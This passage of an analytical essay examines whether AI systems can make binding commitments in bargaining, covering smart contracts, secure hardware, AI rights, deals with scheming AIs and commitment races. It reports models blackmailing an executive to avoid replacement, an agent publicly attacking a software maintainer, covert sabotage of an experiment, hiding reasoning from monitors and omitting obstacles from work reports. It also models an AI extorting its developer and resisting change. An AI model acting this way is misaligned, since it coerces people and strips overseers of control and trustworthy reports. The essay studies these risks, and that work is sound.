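This evidence seems to be getting less reliable. Bensinger reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to deliberately conceal or disguise its reasoning, though it could not yet do so consistently on harder problems. Financial Express reports that the model was also much better than its predecessor at altering its written reasoning when told to. OpenAI added that this did not mean Astra routinely deceived its users, and the model did better than its predecessor in several broader safety tests. In passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2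 Astra is even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Even perfectly honest reasoning would show only what the model intends now. That intention, like Mohan's resolve to pay no more than £55,000, may not last once the other side refuses.

### Deposits and smart contracts

If nobody can inspect an AI system's intentions, controlling what it can do or what it stands to lose may be enough to make its commitments credible. The simplest method is escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit and pays it out under agreed conditions. An AI system, or more realistically its owner, could use escrow to make the house buyer's $5,000 bet, but the seller could still try to buy off whoever held the money. The deposit also influences the system only if the system has been built or instructed to avoid losing its owner's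 money.

With a smart contract, no person has to hold the deposit. The contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, and it moves digital money automatically when its conditions are met. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can also read one another. This makes them the closest existing thing to Tennenholtz's programs. The buyer could even have the contract destroy the $5,000 instead of paying it to anybody, so that nobody would profit from the forfeit. If the contract also had no way to cancel the forfeit, the seller would have no one to bribe.

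But a smart contract can react only to what is on the blockchain or what somebody reports to it. If the buyer pays $16,000 through the contract and slips the seller another $2,000 by bank transfer, the extra payment doesn't trigger the forfeit. The contract works best when the thing at stake is digital and can change hands only through the contract. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) warns that systems of this kind also bring new security risks. It adds that when researchers let language-model agents read each other's programs, the agents both cooperated and deceived each other.

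Bargainers may also struggle to work out which commitments to make. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) examines irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments. Calculating the equilibrium is extremely hard in general, but a fast method exists for games with two such commitments in which the players can see every move.

### Hardware that vouches for software

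Secure hardware can help show which system is running. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. It can send an outsider cryptographic proof of which program it is running, a process called remote attestation. For an AI model, the proof can include a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes.

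Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, consider this practical for large language models because running one securely on a recent type of Nvidia chip slows it by at most 7%. They also list several attacks that have extracted secrets from such hardware, for example by timing how it uses memory. Attestation could in principle let two systems follow Tennenholtz's rule and cooperate only if their fingerprints match. However, it identifies the model without showing how the model will behave, and it does not stop the developer from switching the machine off or running another copy elsewhere.

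Secure hardware may be more useful for committing to forget, which people cannot do. A buyer usually wants to examine a secret before paying for it, but once he has seen it he no longer needs to buy it. Schlegel and Sun propose that an AI system examine the secret inside the sealed environment, which then deletes the secret if there is no sale. The two countries could use the same method. A program could inspect the army, report only whether it was strong, and erase the location of the weak point.

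### Who can be sued?

Companies already make promises that courts can enforce. If a company uses an AI system to negotiate and signs the result, the other side can normally sue the company for breaking the agreement. Schlegel and Sun note that contracts cannot cover every situation and are expensive to enforce. Courts are also slow, and an AI system might complete thousands of deals before a judge heard a dispute over the first.

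A contract binds the company behind an AI system, not the system itself. AI systems generally lack a corporation's "right to be sued" because they cannot own property or be held liable for a debt in their own name. Even if the law changed, a system would need something to lose that its developer could not give back before it could bind itself credibly.

### What is possible now

The table applies these limits to commitments that an AI system or its owner might want to make.

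| Commitment | Possible in 2026? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A short program forfeits a deposit under fixed conditions | Yes | Covers only payments and facts that reach the program |
| A company honours what its AI system agrees | Yes | Depends on courts, and binds only the company |
| A company runs one particular model for a session | Yes, on suitable hardware | Does not show how the model will behave |
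| A large model keeps its own promise for months | No | The developer can change the model |
| Two large models cooperate after reading each other's weights | No | Nobody can prove what the weights will do |

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way round the last limit. Its AI agents make commitments without revealing their code. Each agent proposes an action, sees what the others propose and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise, each agent chooses freely. These agents learned to cooperate better than agents trained by several other methods, but the environment was a simulation that the researchers controlled. Outside the laboratory, a marketplace or payment system that all the parties trusted would have to enforce the commitments.

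A large model can also leave the commitment to a short program, which outsiders can read and perhaps prove things about. The model could later reverse its decision, but the program would already control the money. For a large model to bind itself directly, researchers would need to learn how to verify its behaviour, and its developer would have to give up the power to alter it, perhaps under a law or contract that barred retraining for a fixed period. The developer then couldn't correct the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

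## Would an AI bargaining with humans gain by binding itself?

Suppose engineers solved these problems and an AI system could bind itself so firmly that even its developer could not release it. A company's AI system might be able to design vaccines but also pursue a goal of its own that requires computing power. The system visibly locks itself into refusing to work unless it gets nearly all the benefit. The company must then accept a small share or go without the vaccines, and it does better to accept, like the house seller facing the buyer's bet.

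This argument has five premises:

- The two sides have something to divide.
- The AI can bind itself.
- The humans can see that it has done so.
- The humans have not already bound themselves to refuse.
- The humans would lose more by refusing than by conceding.

Large models cannot yet bind themselves in a way that outsiders can check, but the argument could fail even if they could.

Humans and an AI have something to divide only if each side needs the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives examples of what they might divide, such as computing power, pay for an AI's labour and promises not to sabotage safety research. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect serious conflict mainly with AI systems of roughly human ability. People can switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one may need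 nothing from them.

### How sure would the AI have to be?

A simple model shows how likely a refusal can be before the AI does better by staying flexible. Let *S* be the two sides' combined gain from an agreement, which they split equally if the AI bargains flexibly. If the AI binds itself to demand nearly all of *S*, the humans refuse with probability *p*. When they refuse, they replace the AI or shut it down, and it loses *L*. Binding itself therefore gives the AI (1 − *p*)*S* − *pL* on average, which is more than *S*/2 only if *p* is below (*S*/2)/(*S* + *L*). The table gives this limit for several cases, using invented figures.

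| | Refusal costs the AI nothing | Refusal costs it 100 | Refusal costs it 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***S* = 80** | 50% | 22% | 10.5% |
| ***S* = 10** | 50% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

In the lower row, the company can easily replace the AI with another model that would do almost as well. An agreement with this AI therefore adds little, and the AI would gain by binding itself only if it were almost certain that the humans would concede.

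In the left-hand column, the AI expects the company to shut it down unless they reach an agreement. It has nothing more to lose, so it gains by binding itself if the humans are more likely to concede than to refuse. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that legal penalties cannot deter an AI that already expects humans to switch it off. A developer that wants to discourage threats therefore has a reason to give its AI systems something to lose.

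A smaller demand would not necessarily be safer. With *S* = 80 and *L* = 100, a binding demand for 65% of the gains is worth making only if the chance of refusal is below 8%. In the Copenhagen experiment, 22% of players refused a demand of that size. For a demand of 80%, the chance must be below about 15%, but 70% of players refused. If people treated an AI the same way, it would lose by binding itself to either demand.

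Designers of negotiating software already allow for people refusing low offers. The agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) offers human opponents at least 37% of the money at stake but may offer other AI agents as little as 26%. People might forgive a greedy machine more readily than a greedy person, or they might resent it more.

### Reasons to refuse

Humans may also refuse a demand because conceding would lead to more demands. Suppose the company would lose 40 by conceding and 60 by refusing. If it would never face another demand, it should concede. But if conceding would bring one more demand of the same size, the company would lose 80 by conceding, so it should refuse. A company that runs thousands of copies of the same model has good reason to expect further demands, like the insurance company that will have other accidents to settle.

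The humans who decide may not be the ones who would suffer. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company keeps the benefits of shutting down a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its owner's, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on other people. If the company would lose 40 by conceding and only 10 by refusing, it refuses, even if everyone else would then lose 200. Its directors have the last clear chance to prevent a disaster but too little reason to do so. The same incentives can help an AI that demands less monitoring, since the company may agree readily when the public bears much of the danger.

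A company that wants to concede may still need the consent of its board, a regulator or a government. An AI that has bound itself to a deadline cannot wait past it for them to agree.

A bound AI also cannot lower its demand if it discovers that it underestimated the chance of refusal. With *S* = 80 and *L* = 100, an AI that puts that chance at 10% expects 62 from binding itself, compared with 40 from flexible bargaining. If the true chance is 30%, binding itself will yield only 26 on average. When the humans refuse, they lose the agreement too. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans tests to identify models that endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

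### What if humans commit first?

Humans can move first by setting rules before an AI starts to negotiate. A legislature could forbid companies from conceding to an AI's threats, or a developer could announce that it will shut down any system that makes them. In the model, if such rules made even a quarter of companies certain to refuse, an AI that could not tell which companies those were would do worse by binding itself whenever refusal meant a loss of 100 or more.

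A rule of this kind has the same weaknesses as other commitments. If the AI binds itself without knowing about the rule, both sides are committed and neither gets anything. A company may also secretly break its own policy when the stakes are high, so a law with penalties would be more convincing. Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as a threat. An AI that says it will release private files unless it gets more computing power is plainly making one, but an AI that says it will work less well without more computing power may be giving an accurate warning.

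Broader laws can make concessions harder but also hinder honest bargains. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) cites an analysis of American state legislation that denies AI systems legal personhood. If the law does not allow an AI system to own property, a company cannot easily give it any, whether the system extorted the property or earned it.

### Promises instead of threats

Besides using commitment to take a larger share, an AI could commit itself to keeping its side of a bargain that both parties want. A developer can remove its AI's threats by retraining the system or switching it off. The same power makes the AI's promises easier to believe, because the developer can monitor its work and penalize a breach. An AI dealing with its developer may therefore find it easier to commit itself to a fair trade than to extortion, though ensuring that the humans keep their own promises is a harder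 problem.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate this problem with the game below, which lists the AI's payoff first. A human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI "attack" is an attempt to permanently disempower humanity.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

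Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and AI as a prisoner's dilemma. The kind of commitment that works in chicken would be useless here, because the humans' best response to an AI that binds itself to attack is still to attack. They acknowledge that chicken is another possible model, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Humans might promise never to delete the AI while still making it work mostly for them. In one version, the AI gets 1,500 if it obeys, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and the humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this solution depends on the payoffs. If a lone attacker gained 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to share. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and the humans need more than 3,000 to keep the arrangement, so no division would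 satisfy both.

The humans' promise is also hard to believe because whatever it gives the AI comes out of their own share, so they would gain more by breaking a more generous promise. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to act against it while they still have the advantage.

A contract not to fight would also fail, because if either side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it and no one left to bring a lawsuit.

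Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make small, ordinary contracts, own property, and sue for harm. An AI might then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power. A court could enforce this like any other contract, and both sides would gain. Under current law, the AI could not enforce the contract, and its owner could take whatever it earned.

In their model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but exchanges can be repeated, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack.

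That comparison assumes a very long relationship. If each exchange had more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected gain from trade would be less than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans may have something to offer for a long time, even to an AI that is better at everything, because the AI's time may be too valuable to spend on some tasks. Mutual attack is also still an equilibrium in their final table, because a side that is attacked gets nothing if it trades and 1,000 if it fights back. Contracts make peace possible, but each side must still expect the other to choose it.

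### Paying an AI to confess

Some researchers have proposed deals that developers could offer without waiting for new laws. In June 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discussed schemers, AI systems that secretly work against their developers. A summary of it suggests paying such systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. An AI strong enough to seize power would probably refuse, but a weaker one may have no better option. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that schemers try hard not to get caught, so a confession could be very valuable to a developer.

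Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of seizing power, which it values at 100, and gets nothing if it fails. A payment worth 10 is better for it if it thinks the developer is more than 50% likely to pay. An AI with a 60% chance of success would refuse the same payment even if it were certain to be paid.

The AI has to confess before the developer pays. The developer then has what it wanted and can retrain the AI, which cannot sue for payment. The developer's main reason to pay is that later AI systems may learn how it treated this one. But developers test models with fictional companies and invented emails, so an AI has reason to suspect that the offer is another test.

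*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) addresses this lack of trust. One possible remedy is an independent foundation that would hold the payment, much as in escrow, and look after the AI's interests, so that the AI would not have to rely on its developer. The foundation's trustees would have to resist pressure from the developer and the public. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, safety researchers or independent funders could start themselves, partly because its author thinks strong political support is unlikely.

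It may be unwise to make lasting deals before people understand AI better, but Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while neither side knows how the future will turn out. For example, if an AI and its developer each see an even chance of ending up with nearly all the power, both may prefer to agree now to share it equally. Once one of them has won, the winner has no reason to agree to share.

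### Would an AI rather keep its options open?

An influential argument in AI safety seems to imply that an AI would avoid burning its bridges. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the "instrumental convergence" thesis in 2012. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it, showing that in simplified environments with certain symmetries, most goals favour keeping more outcomes within reach.

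Suppose an AI must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a room from which it can reach any of three other outcomes. If we choose its ranking of the four outcomes at random, there is a 75% chance that it ranks one of those three first, so most rankings give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

This reasoning concerns a single agent in a world that does not react to which options the agent has. An extra option cannot hurt such an agent, because the agent can ignore it. But a bargainer who commits himself, like the driver in chicken, gives up options to influence someone else's choice, and this reasoning does not show whether he gains by doing so.

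A defender of the thesis that most goals favour gaining power can reply that the AI is still seeking control. The house buyer gives up the option of paying more, but he keeps money that he can spend on anything. An AI that won more computing power by binding itself would likewise have more ways to pursue its goals. This reply preserves the thesis but makes an AI's behaviour harder to interpret, because an AI that gives up an option may be either accepting a limit on its power or trying to increase it.

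To make a threat binding, the AI would also first have to stop its developer from changing it, which is the kind of self-protection Omohundro predicted. The developer would probably treat this as an attempt to escape control and might shut the AI down before it made any demand.

### Threats in tests and in practice

*Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies. In its main scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company that was moving away from the goal the model had been told to pursue. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement.

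The researchers had deliberately made other solutions look hopeless, for instance by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

The models made these threats by email, and sending a threat did not commit a model to carrying it out. A model could not reveal anything after the company had wiped it. To make its threat credible, it would have had to schedule the messages in advance and convince the executive that it had done so, much as the Soviet reserve command post was meant to retaliate after the leaders were dead. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife instead of threatening him. This might have distracted him,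 but it also gave up the secret the model could have bargained with.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the test, meaning that none of them resorted to blackmail. But it warns that training on situations very similar to a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere, and that Anthropic's checks cannot rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

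At least one AI agent has attempted coercion outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. Once the attack was published, he could no longer prevent that harm by giving in, so it could influence him only through what the agent might do next.

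An AI may also act secretly because it expects humans to overrule it. Lynch and colleagues placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was running an experiment they might object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. In one of the covert runs, it reasoned that the staff would probably restart the experiment if it cancelled it openly, so it replaced some of the data instead. Secret sabotage can stop an experiment, but it gives no leverage because the humans don't know they have anything to concede. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and ten of the other eleven models never sabotaged the experiment covertly.

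Models' announcements are also weak commitments. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could be different. The action matched the announcement about 70% of the time. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding.

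In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also asked models for their private plans before the models made public announcements in six games. In the conditions with the most deception, when models broke their announcements, they had planned to do so over 90% of the time. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so an AI's record of keeping its word in one kind of negotiation may reveal little about how it will behave in a different kind.

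## What happens when AI systems can bind themselves against each other?

A developer can retrain or switch off an AI system that threatens it, but two AI systems bargaining with each other may have no such power over each other. If both can also bind themselves quickly and permanently, each has a reason to do so first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) named this contest and warned that it could end in disaster for everyone. Kokotajlo called his claims "weakly held", but added a year later that he thought the problem was one of the most important to work on.

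### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo argues that consequentialists, agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about, are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They also give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for them, even if someone created the threat to exploit them. Concern for reputation usually restrains both habits. For example, a child may refuse to give a bully his lunch money for fear of losing it every day. Reputation matters less when a lot depends on a single encounter.

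When two AI systems that can bind themselves bargain, the first to do so can take most of what they are dividing, so both rush to commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has. Each could promise to drop its demand if the two turned out to clash, but the other might then exploit the promise by demanding more.

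Agents can also end up in conflict when they only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each bind themselves to punish bullying, but define it differently. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they must divide 100 computers, and A can use all of them but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as many as B, about 67 to 33. If A has bound itself to fight for 67 and B to fight for 50, they go to war even though each believes it asked only for its fair share.

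*The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons to expect AI systems to bind themselves more than people do. An AI might make a lifelong commitment by altering its own code, and others might be able to check the code. It might also be hard to retaliate against. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He points out how badly this could have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

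An intelligent agent might see the danger of committing too early and take time to think. Kokotajlo accepts that it would consider this danger, but he expects the advantage of going first to make it commit sooner than is good for everyone. Each agent gains from committing early, even though agents as a group gain from learning more first.

### Why prediction can be a handicap

Suppose A can predict exactly what B will do in the game of chicken and always chooses its best response. B knows this, so it binds itself not to yield. A foresees this, yields and gets −1. If neither could predict the other or commit, each would average −0.1 in the randomized equilibrium, so A's foresight leaves A 0.9 worse off.

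The order in which agents learn about each other matters more than the order in which they commit. If A commits itself on Monday to the best response to what it predicts B will do on Tuesday, B has in effect moved first. Even a rough prediction of what an opponent would do may give an agent a reason to yield. An agent that understands this may bind itself before thinking about its opponent at all, when it knows least about the consequences.

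A could protect itself by refusing to predict, like the Copenhagen players who chose not to look at their opponent's demand. But A would then have to guess what B will do, and B could still predict A. Kokotajlo regards a refusal to look as another early commitment. If both refuse to look, they are back in the original game, where they sometimes crash.

### Refusing unfair offers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, replied that such races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and the first binds itself to take $9 or nothing. If the second thinks $5 each is fair, Yudkowsky would have it accept with a probability just under 5/9. The first agent then averages slightly less than $9 × 5/9, or $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5. Binding itself earlier would not help, because the probability depends only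 on the demand. The table uses acceptance rates slightly below the limit.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

The rule also limits the damage when agents honestly disagree about what is fair. If one of them thinks it deserves $5.10, they fail to agree only about 2% of the time. In the dispute over computers, B would accept A's demand for 67 almost three-quarters of the time instead of always going to war.

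The last column shows what an agent gives up by following the rule. Against an opponent committed to taking $9, it gets $0.55, whereas an agent that always accepted would get $1. Refusing is worthwhile only if it discourages such demands, and it cannot discourage an opponent that has already bound itself. Critics added that an opponent could use the same kind of rule to punish anyone who treats $5 as fair instead of $4. Each side would then be pressing the other to accept its idea of fairness, and neither would have an obvious reason to give in.

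Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these cases well. Yudkowsky's agent turns down money to uphold a policy, so it is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense. Kokotajlo worried that people might build consequentialist AIs instead. Standard theories of rationality tell an agent to choose the best response to what others do, which works well in many settings. An AI could pick up this habit early in its development and commit itself before it learned better. He has since become more optimistic, because an agent that expects others to resist has less reason to bully them, but he still treats the problem as a priority.

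Resistance can also fail by accident. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom owns a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He forces the other to work for him. The victim frees himself by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the bomb's owner forgets this for a moment and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, so the owner carries out his threat and both die.

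### Choosing a policy in advance

Some theorists hope that a better theory of rational choice would make racing unnecessary. They propose that an agent should be "updateless" and follow the policy it would have wanted before learning anything about its situation. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid after heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads gains nothing by paying, so it refuses, and for that reason it would have received nothing after tails. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss this policy was worth $450 on average. It needs no commitment device, since it behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

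*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an essay from 2024, objects that an updateless agent's choices depend heavily on its initial beliefs. In the game of chicken, suppose an agent initially believes that 5% of its opponents will refuse to yield whatever it does, and that the rest will yield if it has bound itself but refuse if they see that it is flexible. Binding itself to refuse has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45, while staying flexible means yielding, for a payoff of −1. It would bind itself as long as it believed that fewer than about 18% of opponents would always refuse. If two such agents meet, they crash and lose 10 each. Learning about each other beforehand would not prevent this, because a completely updateless agent ignores what it has learned and keeps to its original policy.

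An agent that does revise its plans avoids this crash, but others can exploit it. The essay describes this as a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the bargaining power that comes from ignoring what one learns. Agents could compromise by learning some things and ignoring others, but they may choose different compromises. The essay gives a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent systems will converge on an approach that reliably keeps them out of commitment races.

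### Is there really a hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) have plenty of time to choose their commitments. The post is mainly about systems so far apart that they know each other only through simulations. Each system only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes, choose a demand near an even split, and attach a limited punishment in case the demands overlap.

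In the post's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie from the other's share for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers a smaller one in return, until both agents are left with 47%. They lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it. But the same rule would leave each with only 20% if both had demanded 60%, and with nothing if both had demanded two-thirds. The rule limits the damage only if the agents guess each other's demands fairly well.

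The author began to doubt the solution within days. On 13 April he gave it a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other too accurately while deciding what to commit to. On 16 April he reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could gain by adding an exception under which it yields to any opponent that bound itself before knowing about the exception. The exception seems safe because nobody is rewarded for exploiting it deliberately, but if agents add it, an opponent that commits to a huge demand without thinking will win, which brings back the race to commit first. He still thought the punishment rule could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

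### Making conflict less destructive

Another approach is to reduce the harm if AI systems fail to agree. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed what they called safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk informally defines these as changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

Making conflict milder isn't enough. Suppose airbags reduce the loss from a crash in chicken from 10 to 2. The drivers have less to fear, so in the randomized equilibrium each now refuses to swerve 50% of the time instead of 10%. They crash a quarter of the time and average a payoff of −0.5 each, which is worse than the −0.1 without airbags. If they had kept refusing only 10% of the time, they would have averaged −0.02.

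The drivers therefore need to fit the airbags and also commit to driving as if they had none. Each could hand the wheel to a program that treats a crash as a loss of 10. They don't have to agree on who should yield, or even predict who will. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) contrasts this kind of change with replacing a game of chicken by a payment of $5 to each player. Whether the payment is an improvement depends on how the game would have gone. The safety of the airbag plan depends on the programs behaving as they would have without airbags. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states a similar assumption, that players who face two games with the same structure will play them the same way.

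An agent can use the same idea against threats by adopting a "surrogate goal". Suppose B threatens to destroy a data centre worth 100 to A unless A pays 30, and A refuses 20% of the time. A loses 44 on average, 24 in payments and 20 in destruction. A could make itself care as much about a worthless computer file as it does about the data centre. B can now threaten to delete the file, which is easier than destroying a data centre. If A pays as often as before, B still collects 24 on average. When A refuses, it loses only the file, so its average loss by its original values falls from 44 to 24.

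Programs can also agree on a fallback. The Center imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor they will build together. One demands 50% of the influence and the other demands 80%. If they fail to agree, the second will set off a doomsday device. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* describes "renegotiation" programs that could prevent this outcome. They make the same demands, but if the demands are incompatible, each program proposes a less destructive outcome, and they adopt it if their proposals match. The two AIs might still struggle for control, but the second would not set off the device.

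### Will agents take part?

An improvement that benefits everyone may still fail if the agents prefer different versions of it, because they then have to bargain over which one to adopt. The work on renegotiation programs found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, and no agent would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. The Center wants to know whether these results still hold under weaker assumptions about what agents believe and what they can verify about each other.

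Agents may also refuse to take part if they expect the other side to do as the drivers with airbags did and demand more once conflict becomes less harmful. The Center has not settled what an agent would have to show to rule this out. A surrogate goal may have to come before any other bargaining commitment. An AI that already cares about the worthless file has a reason to keep its demands moderate, but it would lack that reason if it set its demands first, knowing that only the file would be at risk.

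A developer might also prevent such arrangements by accident. For example, a sensible rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change. The Center suggests a narrow exception for that case. It expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements without prompting, but it isn't overwhelmingly confident, and it has found that current models mostly reason poorly about them.

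### What AI agents do when they bargain

Experiments with current systems show that commitments can help AI agents cooperate, but the commitments tested have mostly been ones that both sides accept. Zhu and colleagues used trial and error to train small agents, not language models, in games where a plan became binding only if everyone agreed to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time. When no joint plan was in force, they learned never to cooperate.

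In a second game, an agent could gain 2 only by making the other lose 1, so no agreement covering a single round could benefit both. When the agents could commit for several rounds, they learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 per round instead of nothing. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, groups of up to ten agents accepted more than 99% of joint plans. But these agents could not race to commit first, because none could bind itself alone and leave the others to adapt.

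Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, gave language models a harder task. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each began with chips mostly of one colour. A player got 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. The researchers tested six models on 80 boards, including 40 where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help.

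Without contracts, the models could break their promises to pay for each other's moves, and they broke 32% of them on average, from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. When a program enforced contracts, the two players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with a contract written in code, but only 46% with one in ordinary language. The models seem to have relied too much on the ordinary-language contracts and stopped making the extra trades they needed.

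On the unequal boards, the enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68%, while the stronger player had no significant gain. The stronger player did better when the models negotiated over points instead of moves. When it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Using a deadline to pressure the other player was usually associated with a net loss on these boards, but with a gain of 1.3 points where both players needed each other.

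These offers did not bind the models that made them. The stronger player could finish without a deal, so "leave it" was closer to a warning than a threat. The models also chose their own tactics, so the 7.4 points may partly reflect which models used the tactic and when. Most models played each board only once under each type of contract, and another language model classified the tactics.

The models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never conceded, although nothing bound them to hold out. A model that never concedes has much the same effect on a crisis as one that has bound itself, except that its opponent cannot know in advance that it will hold out and so has no clear reason to give way. Payne ran the study because earlier writers had theorized about how AI systems would reason in such crises without observing any. His games provide some of those observations, but only from simulations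 in which a war would have harmed no one.

Games like these can reveal weaknesses in particular models, such as Qwen-3-30B's broken promises. They are weaker evidence about more advanced systems, which might be better at recognizing either the danger of a race or the advantage of winning one. Wyse and colleagues' results may also make agreement look too easy, because two copies of one model probably apply the same standard of fairness, whereas the war Kokotajlo describes begins when two AIs apply different standards. A closer test of his argument would pair different models, let each bind itself in secret, and tell each only afterwards what the other had done.
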